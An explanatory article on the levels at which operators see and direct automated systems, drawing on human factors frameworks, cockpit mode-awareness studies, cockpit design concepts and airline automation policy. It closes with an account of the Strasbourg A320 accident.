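# Goals, plans or settings: the levels at which operators see and direct automated systems

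## The levels, from the situation and its goals down to single settings

People who operate automated systems can direct them at different levels. An operator can tell an aircraft to land and leave the automation to work out the route, the descent and when to lower the wheels. Or the operator can set a speed and a heading, wait while the aircraft turns, then set the next speed and heading, until the aircraft is lined up with the runway. The automation moves the surfaces on the wings and tail in both cases, but only in the second does the operator decide every turn.

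Human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, has several schemes for describing this difference. They matter to anyone who designs a cockpit, a control room or a program that acts on its own, because the designer has to decide what the operator can see and change. A pilot who can only order a landing can't ask for a wider turn, and one who can only set headings has to work out the whole landing alone, perhaps while something else is going wrong.

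### Six levels of control work

One such scheme is part of the Joint Control Framework, a method that Jonas Lundberg and his colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden use to analyse how people and automation control something together. The scheme has six levels of cognitive control, each a kind of control work, from interpreting the situation at the top to a single physical act at the bottom. *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg, Arvola and Lundin Palmerius, 2021) defines all six and sorts them into three pairs. Frames and goals concern why the system acts, values and plans concern what it does, and the bottom two levels concern how it does it. The landing in the table below was made up to fit these definitions. The group's own examples come mostly from air traffic control and drones.

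| Level | The control work at this level | A landing, as an illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frame | Understanding what kind of situation this is | A routine arrival, or a flight that has to get down now |
| 5. Goals (also called effects) | Settling which effects to bring about | Everyone safely on the ground at this airport by half past four |
| 4. Values | Settling how far to pursue each goal when goals compete | Ten minutes of delay is a fair price for a wider gap to the aircraft ahead |
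| 3. Plans (called generic) | Choosing a reusable plan and following its progress | A standard approach, with a climb back up if the runway does not come into sight |
| 2. Implementation | Fitting the plan to this case and to the limits of the equipment | This runway and this descent path, with turns that suit the aircraft's present weight |
| 1. Physical | Acting on particular objects and reading their state | Turning the heading knob, reading the height |

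The frame governs every level below it, and people mostly take it for granted. Lundberg and colleagues point out that one person may see a drone as entertainment and another as a delivery, and that such differences can grow into conflicts of interest. A crew that regards its arrival as routine will accept a long detour around other traffic, but a crew that regards the same arrival as a fuel emergency won't, and its decisions will differ at every level, down to single settings.

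Goals and values are easy to run together. A goal names a quality that someone wants, such as safety or accessibility. Values concern degree: how much of the quality the system achieves, where the threshold lies, what to give up when safety and punctuality pull apart. They also include performance indicators, which stand in for a goal without measuring it completely. (An airport can meet its target for average delay and still strand the one passenger who had a connection.)

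A plan can be reused in different situations. Overtaking another vehicle is a plan because any driver can do it on any road, but its implementation depends on the particular car's acceleration and turning circle. Implementation details can also affect goals higher up the scale. For example, the noise of a particular drone may interfere with a goal that the people who chose the drone had set at level 5.

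The border between the two lowest levels is less firm than the table suggests, and the group's descriptions of it vary. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) places an air traffic controller's work at level 2 when the controller gives a specific aircraft a specific constraint, for instance to make it turn. It also lists giving constraints at level 1, with a radio utterance as the example. In other work, the group puts telling a vehicle its constraint at level 1 and keeps level 2 for cases where someone must also consider what the vehicle can do, such as how tightly it can turn.

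The heading and speed in the opening example are targets, values that the operator tells the automation to hold. The content of the order (turn to 240 degrees, which this aircraft can manage before the hills) most likely belongs to the implementation level, while the spoken words or the twist of the knob belong to the physical level. For most purposes, it matters little which of these two levels a heading is assigned to. In both cases it is below the plan and doesn't show what the turn is for.

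People also don't work through the levels in order. The Joint Control Framework includes a notation that looks like a musical score, with six lines for the levels, time running from left to right, and a dot for each perception, decision or action. In the drone paper, Lundberg and colleagues used it on an episode from a simulated city, in which the operator's goal is an efficient airspace with few conflicts. At 13 seconds the operator puts two planned delivery services on the display, which is an action at level 3. Three seconds later the operator sees that their routes cross and decides, at level 6, that the situation is a possible conflict between them. At 26 seconds the operator reads the plan for the first service (speed, altitude, drones per minute), at 35 starts a simulation of it, at 41 reads the plan for the second, and at 47 is back at level 6 after noticing that altitudes coincide.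 In that stretch the operator reaches the top level twice and never uses the bottom one. The researchers built and coded the scenario themselves, so it is more a demonstration of the notation than evidence of how operators behave. Still, if the display had shown only the position of each drone, this operator would have had to piece together both plans from the drones' movements.

### How much the machine does is a different question

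The older and more familiar way to describe automation is by its level, which is how much of a task, of any kind, the machine does and how much the human does. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out the original scheme in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea machines, and many variants have followed. The levels range from a person doing everything to the machine doing everything. In between, the machine may offer suggestions, act once a person agrees, or act unless a person objects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a scale of this type for artificial intelligence. At level 1 the machine gathers and analyses information for people, at level 2 people delegate tasks to it or collaborate with it, and at level 3 it runs by itself, with or without a human monitor.

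Such a scale leaves out the nature of the task. Suppose two drones fly over farmland without any human involvement. One follows the same survey lines every morning. The other picks which fields to survey, and if it detects smoke, it drops the survey to look for the fire. Both are at the top of the scale of automation, even though the first carries out a fixed plan and the second chooses its own goals. Anyone responsible for the drones would want to know about this difference.

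The grid below combines the two scales, with the level of cognitive control down the side and the level of automation along the top. It places two systems, again as illustrations. A lane-keeping system steers a car between the road markings. A diversion adviser proposes alternative airports to a crew that can't reach its destination, and ranks them by weather, distance and runway length.

| | The person does it | The machine proposes, the person decides | The machine does it |
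|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Frame | Lane-keeper, diversion adviser | | |
| 5. Goals | Lane-keeper | Diversion adviser | |
| 4. Values | Lane-keeper | Diversion adviser | |
| 3. Plans | Lane-keeper, diversion adviser | | |
| 2. Implementation | Diversion adviser | | Lane-keeper |
| 1. Physical | Diversion adviser | | Lane-keeper |

The adviser takes part in deciding where a hundred people will spend the night, while the lane-keeper only steers the car through the next bend. A ranking by automation alone would miss this difference and put the lane-keeper first, because it steers without needing approval. The grid also shows that each system has several levels of automation, depending on the row.

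Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou tried such a grid in 2026 on six concepts for digital assistants in aviation, assessing one key scenario from each in online workshops. Most of the concepts spanned several levels of automation, and the added scale showed where in that range the human and the AI did their main cognitive work. They summarise the usual scale as showing who has control, and the second scale as showing what that control is over. The test was modest, because the concepts came from a single industry and the question was whether the grid enriched people's description of a system, which is much easier to show than that it improves the system.

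Single scales are still popular and have spread to software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks AI agents by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver role does not specify whether the user approves a goal, a whole plan or one click.

Some researchers doubt that levels of automation are worth keeping. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argued in 2018 that the idea had lost its relevance as a basis for design. They said that in complex workplaces it had failed to predict things designers care about, such as workload, task performance and situation awareness (how well operators know what is going on). They wanted researchers to look for something else instead of drawing up ever finer scales. In the same journal issue, David Kaber defended the idea against earlier critics who had found it a poor starting point for cooperation between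 people and machines. He thought that people often confuse levels of automation with levels of autonomy and then blame the scale for the confusion. He also argued that the engineers who build a system need to know who does what in which situation, and that a scale of automation is a convenient way to tell them.

These positions are largely compatible. Jamieson and Skraaning wanted a scale for predicting how people will cope, while Kaber wanted one for specifying a design, and a scale can do the second clearly without doing the first. Kaber's distinction between automation and autonomy also leads to the second axis of the grid. But the demand for prediction applies to that axis too. Unless someone shows that how well operators cope depends on the level of cognitive control at which a machine involves them, the six levels will only be a tidier vocabulary. Evidence from cockpits, plants and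 control rooms is therefore more informative than any argument about the scales.

### Rasmussen's hierarchy and Hollnagel's loops

The six levels come from work on industrial plants. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, wanted to help operators during disturbances, when a control room shows so many readings that it is hard to see what they mean together. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, proposed that a computer should combine the plant's measurements into information at several levels of abstraction, using a description of the plant that identifies which variables matter at each level. Rasmussen (1985), in *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, used the same structure to describe what a decision-maker knows about a complex system.

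This structure is the abstraction hierarchy, in which each level gives the reason for the level below it and the means for the level above it. An operator who wants to know why a pump in a power station runs looks one level up and finds cooling. The plant needs cooling to keep its energy in balance, since heat has to leave as fast as the fuel produces it, and it needs that balance to fulfil its purpose of making electricity without harming anyone. To see how the plant does this, the operator looks back down the levels. The plant keeps its energy in balance by cooling, and it cools by means of the pump, which is a grey casing behind the second door on the left. Rasmussen called the five levels, from top to bottom, functional purpose, abstract function, generalised function, physical function and physical form.

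The lower five levels of the Joint Control Framework closely follow Rasmussen's hierarchy, and the frame is added on top. A description of a plant can begin with the purpose its designers gave it, but an operator must first work out what kind of situation this is, and two operators may differ about it. The six levels also describe the work of controlling a system, whereas Rasmussen's hierarchy describes the system itself. The Linköping papers often describe both at once, so level 1 includes an aircraft's position as well as the controller's act of looking at it.

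*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* argues that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems, and illustrates some of them with examples from power plants. The hierarchy can cause confusion because it combines two relations, from means to ends and from parts to wholes. A pump is a means of cooling and also a part of the cooling system, so an analyst who moves up a level may be following either relation. The six levels seem to have similar problems, since the radioed constraint fits both level 2 and level 1. Analysts who use them will probably disagree about borderline cases, but the difference between a goal and a knob is much harder to dispute.

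Rasmussen also distinguished three levels of human performance. These describe how a person handles information, whereas the levels of cognitive control describe what the person is deciding. In skill-based behaviour a person acts smoothly and without deliberation, as a pilot does when holding the nose steady in gusts. In rule-based behaviour a person recognises a familiar sign and applies a stored rule, such as climbing away if no runway is in sight at the minimum height. In knowledge-based behaviour no rule fits, and the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works. A decision about goals can easily take less thought than one about a single setting. For example, a captain may choose the destination purely out of habit but spend five minutes working out what one unfamiliar switch does.

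Erik Hollnagel's models also account for time and pressure. His Contextual Control Model describes four modes of human control: scrambled, opportunistic, tactical and strategic. A pilot in the scrambled mode takes whatever action comes to mind, while one in the strategic mode plans well ahead. These modes are states of the person, whereas a mode of the automation is a state of the machine that determines its targets and how it reaches them. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, uses "cognitive control" in Hollnagel's sense and studies how it shifts under mental load. Other writers may use the phrase differently, so readers may need to check which sense is meant.

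In his later Extended Control Model, Hollnagel described control as several loops that run at the same time. An outer loop sets goals, and loops inside it track progress against a plan, adjust the course, and make the small continuous corrections that hold it. Each loop's output sets the goal for the loop inside it. The Joint Control Framework adopts this idea of simultaneous layers, which explains how a person and a machine can control the same aircraft at the same time, with one running the outer loops and the other the inner ones. This arrangement may fail if the outer loop's goal changes and the change isn't passed inward, because the inner loop will continue to hold the old course accurately.

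### Seeing a level and setting it

Operators can see a level if the system shows them what it is doing there, and they can set a level if they can change it. They may be able to do one without the other. A driver with a navigation device sets a goal (the address) and perhaps a value (no toll roads), then sees the implementation turn by turn. A passenger in a lift sets a floor and sees the floor number change.

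Researchers have tended to study either what operators see or how they direct a system. Rasmussen and Lind wanted to show operators a disturbed plant at more than one level. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2020) dealt with directing in *Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams*. They object that levels of automation centre on the technology, and they classify systems by the input required from the operator, in five steps: direct, augmented, parametric, goal-oriented and mission-capable. Dialling in a speed and a heading is parametric input, for example, while ordering a landing is goal-oriented. They found all five steps among existing systems, many of which let the operator work at more than one. They suggest that coarser input takes less of the operator's attention and that a choice of steps may make a system more flexible. Both suggestions are plausible, but they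 rest on an analysis of systems and would need measurements of operators to support them.

Operators can see an automated system at one level and direct it at another. An operator who orders a landing is delegating, which means giving the automation a goal, a plan or a task, with or without limits on how to carry it out. The operator no longer has to set the headings but may still need to see them, because a turn towards the wrong runway shows in the aircraft's heading long before it shows in the result. When a pilot sets headings by hand, the goal and the plan exist only in the pilot's head, so the automation has nothing to check the headings against and will hold even a wrong one.

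The level at which people work also depends on their role. *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams* (Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, 2006) applied Rasmussen's hierarchy to teams that supervise partly automated systems. Managers worked mainly at the level of purposes and abstract functions, and operating staff at the level of equipment and its physical form. A display that suits a manager may therefore be nearly useless to a technician. One person may also need to change levels within a minute, as in the drone scenario.

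Designers must choose the level that the display shows first and the level at which the operator gives the first order. The operator may be able to move up or down from there, but each move takes time and some may be impossible. An interface that starts low gives quick and exact control but leaves the operator to work out the overall situation. Starting high spares the operator the detail, which helps unless the fault lies in that detail. The Linköping group has proposed that automation should address people at the level where they are already working, so that a controller who is weighing safety against delay gets a question about safety and delay. That seems sensible where roles are stable and there is time to answer. It is harder to apply when the person has misunderstood the situation, because a question about goals may do nothing to correct the misunderstanding.

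## An airliner's approach, set by flight plan, by target or by hand

An airline crew can direct an aircraft at three levels during one flight: by entering a route into the flight management computer, by dialing targets into the autopilot panel, or by flying by hand. Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues point out in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept* that engineers designed the equipment for each level as an independent system, so crews must master, choose between and manage three interfaces.

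One descent is enough to show how they differ. Suppose an aircraft is 9,000 feet above the runway with 35 nautical miles still to fly, and the radio beam that normally marks the final slope is out of service. The crew wants to come down on a straight path of 3 degrees, the usual angle for an approach. (The figures that follow leave out some details, such as the level stretch that a jet often needs to slow down.)

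### The same descent on three sets of controls

To use the flight plan, the pilots select the approach on a small screen with a keypad. The approach is a list of named points, some of them with limits on height or speed. *Flight Management Systems*, a handbook chapter, explains that the flight management system then combines the legs of the route, the limits and the aircraft's performance into a trajectory that covers position, height and time. In this case the system calculates that a 3-degree path meets 9,000 feet about 28 miles from the runway, so it keeps the aircraft level for seven miles and then starts down. It also calculates the turns and speeds. The map display shows the route as a line, and a pointer beside it shows how far the aircraft is above or below the computed path.

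An air traffic controller may then tell the crew to turn left to a heading of 250 degrees and descend to 3,000 feet. These are targets, and the quickest way to comply is to dial them into the autopilot panel, which has knobs for heading, speed, height and rate of descent, and buttons that select modes. The autopilot calculates the bank and nose attitude needed to hold the targets, and the autothrottle calculates the thrust. The displays show each target next to the present value. The line on the map may still show the old route, which the aircraft is no longer following.

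A pilot flying by hand sets the nose attitude, bank and thrust directly and reads the results from the basic instruments. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display, can show which attitude would keep the aircraft on the computed path, so that the pilot only has to follow the bars. Pilots call deciding where the aircraft should go "guidance" and moving it there "control". When a pilot flies by hand with the flight director on, the computer still provides the guidance and the pilot handles only the control.

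| | By flight plan | By target | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pilot sets | The approach, with its points and limits | Heading, speed, height, rate of descent, and the modes | Nose attitude, bank, thrust |
| What the machine works out | Start of descent, turns, speeds, and everything to the right | Attitude, bank and thrust that hold the targets | Little, unless the flight director is on |
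| What the displays show | Route, distance from the computed path, active modes | Targets beside present values, active modes | Attitude, speed, height, rate of descent |
| Level of cognitive control at which the pilot acts | Mostly plans | Mostly implementation | Physical |

Crews also mix these levels, and Goodrich and colleagues note that control of the route, descent and speed may be spread over all three interfaces at once. For example, the flight plan might control the turns while one pilot sets the rate of descent on the panel and moves the thrust levers by hand. The question "is the automation flying?" then has no single answer, and each pilot has to remember which level controls the route, the descent and the speed.

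Moving between the columns takes work too. If the controller turns the aircraft off its route and later clears it to rejoin, someone has to translate the clearance into a form the computer accepts, often close to the ground and in busy airspace. Goodrich and colleagues list this translation among the causes of sudden peaks in workload. They also object that pilots type codes for places instead of pointing at a map. Before American Airlines flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, the crew had entered a waypoint unrelated to the intended route.

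### Who works out the 740 feet a minute

Near the runway the aircraft in this example has slowed to 140 knots over the ground. A knot is one nautical mile, or 6,076 feet, per hour, so the aircraft covers 140 × 6,076 / 60, about 14,180 feet, every minute. On a 3-degree path it has to lose height at that speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle:

14,180 × tan 3° = 14,180 × 0.0524 ≈ 743 feet a minute

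Pilots have a shortcut, which is to multiply the ground speed by five. That gives 700, close enough to start with and correct afterwards.

Of the six levels, the 3-degree path belongs to the plan, and the descent rate of 740 feet a minute belongs to its implementation however the crew flies. The pilot has to calculate the rate only when working at the implementation level, with the autopilot panel or by hand. When the pilot works at the level of plans, the computer calculates the rate, and the crew may never think about it. Some autopilot panels accept an angle instead of a rate, so the machine does this calculation while the pilot handles the rest of the descent.

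The difference matters when the wind changes. Suppose the pilot has dialled in a descent of 740 feet a minute and a headwind then drops by 20 knots. The airspeed is the same, but the ground speed is now 160 knots, and a 3-degree path needs about 850 feet a minute. The autopilot still holds 740, which now gives a path of about 2.6 degrees, and five miles later the aircraft is some 200 feet too high. Nothing has failed, but if the crew had been flying by flight plan, the computer would have increased the descent rate automatically.

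If the pilots select the approach to the wrong runway in the flight plan, the computer will follow that path just as exactly, correcting for the wind. Checking the rate of descent won't reveal the mistake, since a 3-degree path to either runway needs 740 feet a minute at 140 knots. But a pilot who sees 1,500 feet a minute at that speed can tell that the aircraft is not on a normal approach path, without knowing which mode is active or what it is supposed to do.

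### What pilots know about the active mode

Pilots learn the active modes from the flight mode annunciator, a row of abbreviations on the main display. The mode can determine whether the aircraft follows a target set by the pilot or the programmed flight plan. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, give an example from the NASA researcher Everett Palmer. In a climb, a pilot sets an altitude on the panel, and the aircraft is due to level off there. If the system changes to a certain other mode, the aircraft instead levels off at the altitude programmed in the flight management computer, even though the pilot's target is still on the panel.

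Many pilots have admitted that such behaviour puzzles them. According to Feary and colleagues, Earl Wiener asked almost 300 pilots in 1989 about the automation of the Boeing 757. About 55% agreed that things still happened that surprised them, and about 30% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. When Nadine Sarter and David Woods put the same statements to pilots of another type of aircraft, 67% and 40% agreed. Those pilots had trouble picturing the vertical path the aircraft was flying and predicting what the vertical navigation would do next. Agreeing that one is sometimes surprised is weak evidence of danger, because a pilot could agree after a single odd level-off in ten years.

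Incident reports give some idea of where the surprises start. Feary and colleagues cite a review of 184 reports that crews sent to NASA's voluntary reporting system between 1990 and 1994. In 46% of them, a pilot had entered the flight plan incorrectly. In 20%, pilots failed to notice or anticipate a mode change, and in 18% they didn't know the equipment well enough. The categories overlap, and crews chose what to report, so the percentages don't measure how often each problem occurs. Still, the most common human contribution in these reports was a mistake at the level of plans. In some incidents, pilots discovered such an error from the altimeter and vertical speed indicator, so they knew what the aircraft was doing but not what state the automation was in.

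Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) had twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, recorded their eye movements and actions, and examined their knowledge of the modes. The pilots watched the basic flight parameters much more than the indications of how the automation was configured. They often failed to verify a mode they had just selected or to notice one that had changed by itself.

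The researchers had also planted some faults. In one, the aircraft was cruising in a vertical navigation mode labelled VNAV ALT, which holds the altitude. The label had to read VNAV PTH, for path, for the planned descent to begin. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the path mode before the point where the aircraft should have started down. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

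A brighter label or a chime might have helped the pilots who never looked, but these nine had the information in view. They may have missed that the submode was wrong, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Mumaw and Billman allow for both. In either case, the label showed the state of the machine, but the pilots needed to know about the plan, specifically that the aircraft was not going to descend. Someone who knows the modes well can work this out from the label, but that is an extra step, and most of these experienced pilots didn't take it in time. The exact proportion may not generalize, since it comes from 20 pilots and a single artificial fault.

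Mumaw co-wrote both papers, and the later one is largely a warning about his own kind of data, which shows where pilots look. A pilot can look at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to a radio call, and can also notice a change out of the corner of the eye without looking directly at it. Mumaw and Billman therefore want researchers to trace every step from looking, through awareness and understanding, to action. They suggest that the right control action may be the best single sign that every step has worked.

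Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) reports eye-tracking data from 17 Boeing 737 crews, which suggest that this protection may be weaker than it appears. With the autopilot engaged, the flying pilots' mean viewing time on the main flight reference, which shows the aircraft's attitude, fell from 212.8 to 47.8 seconds, while their time on the navigation display rose from 18 to 52.5 seconds. The monitoring pilots did not compensate, as their time on the flight reference also fell, from 58.5 to 39.8 seconds, and their time on the navigation display rose from 36.4 to 50.5 seconds. If crews generally do this, both pilots will tend to miss problems at the same level of control.

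### Naming the behaviour instead of the mode

If pilots have trouble working out the aircraft's behaviour from the name of a mode, the display could describe the behaviour instead. Feary and colleagues built such a display for the MD-11, a long-range jet, and called it the Guidance-Flight Mode Annunciator. It showed what the aircraft was doing and the targets it was using, rather than the control modes named on the ordinary annunciator. For example, "idle thrust" might become "descending to get back to the path" (invented wording). The team started from an exact description of the avionics software so that the words would match the system's actual behaviour rather than a manual's description of it.

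A survey of MD-11 pilots first confirmed that the automation often surprised them, some behaviours much more than others. The researchers then had three groups of airline pilots fly a complete flight in an MD-11 simulator. One group had special training in the logic of the vertical guidance, another had the same training plus the new display, and the third served as a comparison. The training improved pilots' performance, and the training and display together improved it more.

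This result is encouraging, and it comes from an experiment with working pilots, which are too rare in this field. The comparison between the two trained groups supports the claim that the display helped beyond the training itself. But no group had the new display without the training. Plain words might save a moment of thought for pilots who already understand the logic, while pilots who don't understand it might still be unable to predict what comes next. The team also included staff from Honeywell, which made the avionics, and from the aircraft's manufacturer. That gave the researchers access to the software they needed, but it is also a reason for an independent team to repeat the experiment.

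The display shifted what pilots could see from the machine's state up towards the plan, but they still set the same modes and targets through the same panels.

### One stick in place of three panels

Goodrich and colleagues, at NASA and the German Aerospace Centre (DLR), wanted to change the setting as well, and took the horse as their model. A rider can read a map in a crowded park because the horse avoids the trees. The rider can also feel where the horse is going through the reins and the saddle, and can either leave the path to the horse or shorten the reins and steer closely, without a separate panel for each.

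In the aircraft version, called H-mode, the pilot uses a force-feedback stick and a speed lever for everything from steering to automatic landings. With a tight rein, the pilot steers from moment to moment, and the automation offers little or no help unless it detects a hazard. It can then push the stick away from the danger, and the pilot can push back. With a loose rein, the automation carries out a task such as flying a published procedure, and the pilot can feel its commands by resting a hand on the stick. The pilot can return to a tight rein with a sustained, firm input.

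In the example approach, the pilot would steer towards a marker on the display that represents a point on the procedure. The system would highlight the procedure to show that it could take over, and the pilot would accept by signalling yes. During the landing, light pressure on the stick would move the aircraft's intended touchdown point, so the pilot could adjust one detail of the landing without taking over the whole task. Such an adjustment is awkward with the usual equipment.

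The way the design handles decision points is perhaps its best part. At decision height, the point on an approach where the crew must either continue to the runway or climb away, the pilot must make an input to confirm the landing. Without that input, the aircraft climbs away. This also helps the system detect early if the pilot is distracted or unconscious.

H-mode's designers let pilots program it only a short way ahead, because they wanted pilots physically involved at regular intervals. They left the planning of the whole flight to a separate system, so a wrong destination or a misunderstood clearance would have to be caught outside H-mode.

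The evidence is also thin. In an exploratory study, a small group of people used a force-feedback stick to control a simulated vehicle that could only speed up, slow down or keep its distance from the one in front. A researcher behind a curtain played part of the automation through a linked stick. The participants found the interaction mostly intuitive. Goodrich and colleagues planned two simulator studies, one of them to compare H-mode with manual control and with conventional full automation, but their paper reports no results from either. They still had to find out, among other things, whether a tug on the stick would be clear enough in turbulence.

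### An assistant for clearances and decisions

Newer work adds an assistant at the upper levels and leaves the flying controls alone. JARVIS, an EU-funded research project, has developed an AI-based cockpit assistant called AIR-DA, which Collins Aerospace built with Boeing. DLR tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator from 29 September to 30 October 2025. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes the trial.

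Each pilot went through three situations, once with the assistant and once without. During taxiing and take-off, the assistant followed radio exchanges with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances. In the cruise, it supported the pilots' situation awareness and decisions, and before landing it helped them prepare for arrival. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and which strategic decisions they made about the rest of the flight. They also studied workload and situation awareness, and afterwards asked the pilots how much they trusted the system.

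One of the stated questions was how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it sufficiently. The team was still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the trial, so the article gives no answer. Because the trial compares flights with and without the assistant, it may be better suited to showing whether the assistant changes workload or decisions. A test of how much explanation pilots need should vary the amount they get, and the article doesn't mention doing this. The team will presumably have to rely mostly on the pilots' own comments, although the things people say make them trust a system don't always help them use it well.

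This is more pressing because the trial's results are meant to show how far an assistant can support a lone pilot, for part or all of a flight. With two pilots, either can catch a bad suggestion about the arrival. A lone pilot would have to judge the suggestion while flying the aircraft.

### What the certification rule asks for, and what airlines tell their crews

Section 25.1302 of the US standards for transport aircraft, adopted in 2013, sets out what a cockpit must let its crew see and do. According to the US Department of Transportation's summary of the final rule, it aims to reduce crew errors that result from design and to help crews detect and manage the errors they still make. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, under *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*. The European text, EASA's CS 25.1302, is nearly the same.

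The rule requires the manufacturer to give crews the information they need for their tasks, clearly and with suitable precision, in a form they can use given how urgent and frequent the tasks are. Where safety depends on it, crews must also be able to tell how their actions affect the aircraft. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". As far as practicable, the equipment must also help crews manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make in service. This last requirement does not cover clumsy hand flying or reckless or malicious acts.

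The rule doesn't specify a level, so manufacturers could satisfy it with very different displays. That is probably sensible, because the right level depends on the task, but it leaves the difficult choice of level to judgement. The nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT did nothing, although the label was legible and correct and the mode did what its designers intended. Whether the mode's behaviour was "predictable" depends on who is predicting it. The rule's standard is qualified crews trained to use the equipment, so a manufacturer might respond to a confusing mode with more training instead of a clearer display. The FAA's guidance under the same title (2013) recommends ways to design and evaluate controls, displays and system behaviour. The rule is also a condition for certifying a design, so it has little effect on cockpits that regulators approved before it existed.

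Airlines settle the rest through policy, telling crews which controls to use and when. The earlier tendency was towards as much automation as possible. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) quotes the US airlines' association, which recalled that in the 1970s and early 1980s people expected this to reduce workload and increase safety. The association thought that many of those benefits had been achieved, but said that incidents and accidents had cast doubt on the assumption that the maximum available automation is always appropriate. It also complained that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine.

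Some airlines then regulated the equipment mode by mode. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that safety planners wanted crews to make more use of modes that guide the aircraft down a vertical path, to help prevent accidents during approach and landing, but airline policies prohibited some modes or required others. Such policies are easy to teach and check. However, they fix the choice of mode in advance, so a crew may have to set a descent rate of 740 feet a minute by hand when the aircraft could have computed and followed the slope itself.

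*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* instead recommends that airlines base their policy on managing the flight path and treat automated systems as one tool among others for doing so. It also recommends that they identify suitable occasions for flying by hand, distinguish guidance from control, and encourage crews to answer "unable" when a controller asks for something they can't safely do. IATA, the international airline association, also bases its recommendations on flight path management. In the terms used here, the newer advice prescribes a goal and lets the crew choose the level, whereas the older policies prescribed settings. Airlines may follow these recommendations closely or hardly at all.

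Leaving the choice to the crew works only if the pilots can still use every option. A paper for the assembly of ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, described manual flying skills as essential when automated systems do not work as intended. It called for ICAO to establish how widespread dependence on automation is and how airline pilots can stay able to manage the flight path by hand. A pilot who has for years let the automation fly every descent from the flight plan may remember that an approach at 140 knots requires a descent of about 740 feet a minute, but still be slow to find the attitude and thrust that produce it.

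## Three accidents in which crew and automation were at odds

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 descended towards Strasbourg at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the rate its approach required, and neither pilot remarked on it. In April 1994 the pilots of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot was trimming it up to climb away. In July 2013 the crew of a Boeing 777 at San Francisco let the speed fall because they expected the autothrottle to hold it. All three crews wanted an ordinary landing, and the equipment probably worked as designed. The mismatch between crew and automation arose at a different point in each accident, and the chances of noticing it also differed.

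### Strasbourg: 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet a minute

Air Inter flight 148, an A320, left Lyon with 96 people on board. A single knob on the A320's autopilot panel sets either the angle of the flight path or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A separate button, some distance away, switches between the two modes. On this aircraft, the window above the knob showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "33".

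At a ground speed of 145 knots, descending at about 850 feet a minute gives a path of 3.3 degrees, while descending at 3,300 feet a minute gives a path of nearly 13 degrees.

The crew had changed plans late. They had prepared to approach the runway from the opposite end and then circle round, while the controller expected them to fly straight in. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the captain gave up his plan when the controller warned of a delay, and accepted radar guidance back to the start of the straight approach. In his briefing he converted the chart's 5.5% slope into an angle of 3.3 degrees.

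| Time (UTC) | The crew | The aircraft and its displays |
|---|---|---|
| 18:17:53 | Start the turn towards the approach | The autopilot is almost certainly in the heading and vertical speed modes |
| 18:19:15 | The copilot says again that the turn is too tight, and the captain selects a new heading | The aircraft is still left of the approach track |
| 18:19:39 | Start the descent 11.2 miles from the beacon, as the procedure requires | The panel window probably shows "33" |
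| 18:19:56 | The copilot confirms that the wheels are down | The vertical speed indicator is at the end of its scale and has turned amber |
| 18:20:09 | The captain notices the high speed and extends the airbrakes | The aircraft is already below the intended path |
| 18:20:19 | Neither pilot calls out the height at 9 miles | The aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum for that distance |
| 18:20:21 | The captain says something about not descending, and the copilot reports their position relative to the track | The descent continues at 3,300 feet a minute |
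| 18:20:37 | No attempt to pull up | The aircraft hits a wooded mountain in the dark |

Eighty-seven people died. The flight recorder had not stored the mode or the number on the panel, so the investigating commission had to infer both by simulating the descent in each mode. The steepest angle the panel accepts, 9.9 degrees, would have produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet a minute. The autopilot also jolts the elevator slightly as it nears its target, and the recorded jolt came when the simulation predicted it for a target of 3,300 feet a minute. These two findings made the commission almost certain about the mode.

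The reason the target was 3,300 was much less certain. *Direct Causes of the Accident* (FAA, 2022), which reproduces the commission's conclusions, lists two kinds of error as "quite probable". The captain may have thought he was setting an angle, because he had forgotten to change the mode or had pressed the wrong button (an identically shaped button next to the knob displays altitude in metres). Or he may have known that he was setting a rate and dialled the number from his briefing out of habit. The commission considered a fault in the panel very improbable but could not rule it out. Investigators knew of one panel that had corrupted a pilot's selection, eight months after the accident, and the worldwide fleet had flown about 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992. Confusion between an angle and a rate is therefore the best explanation available, though it has not been proved.

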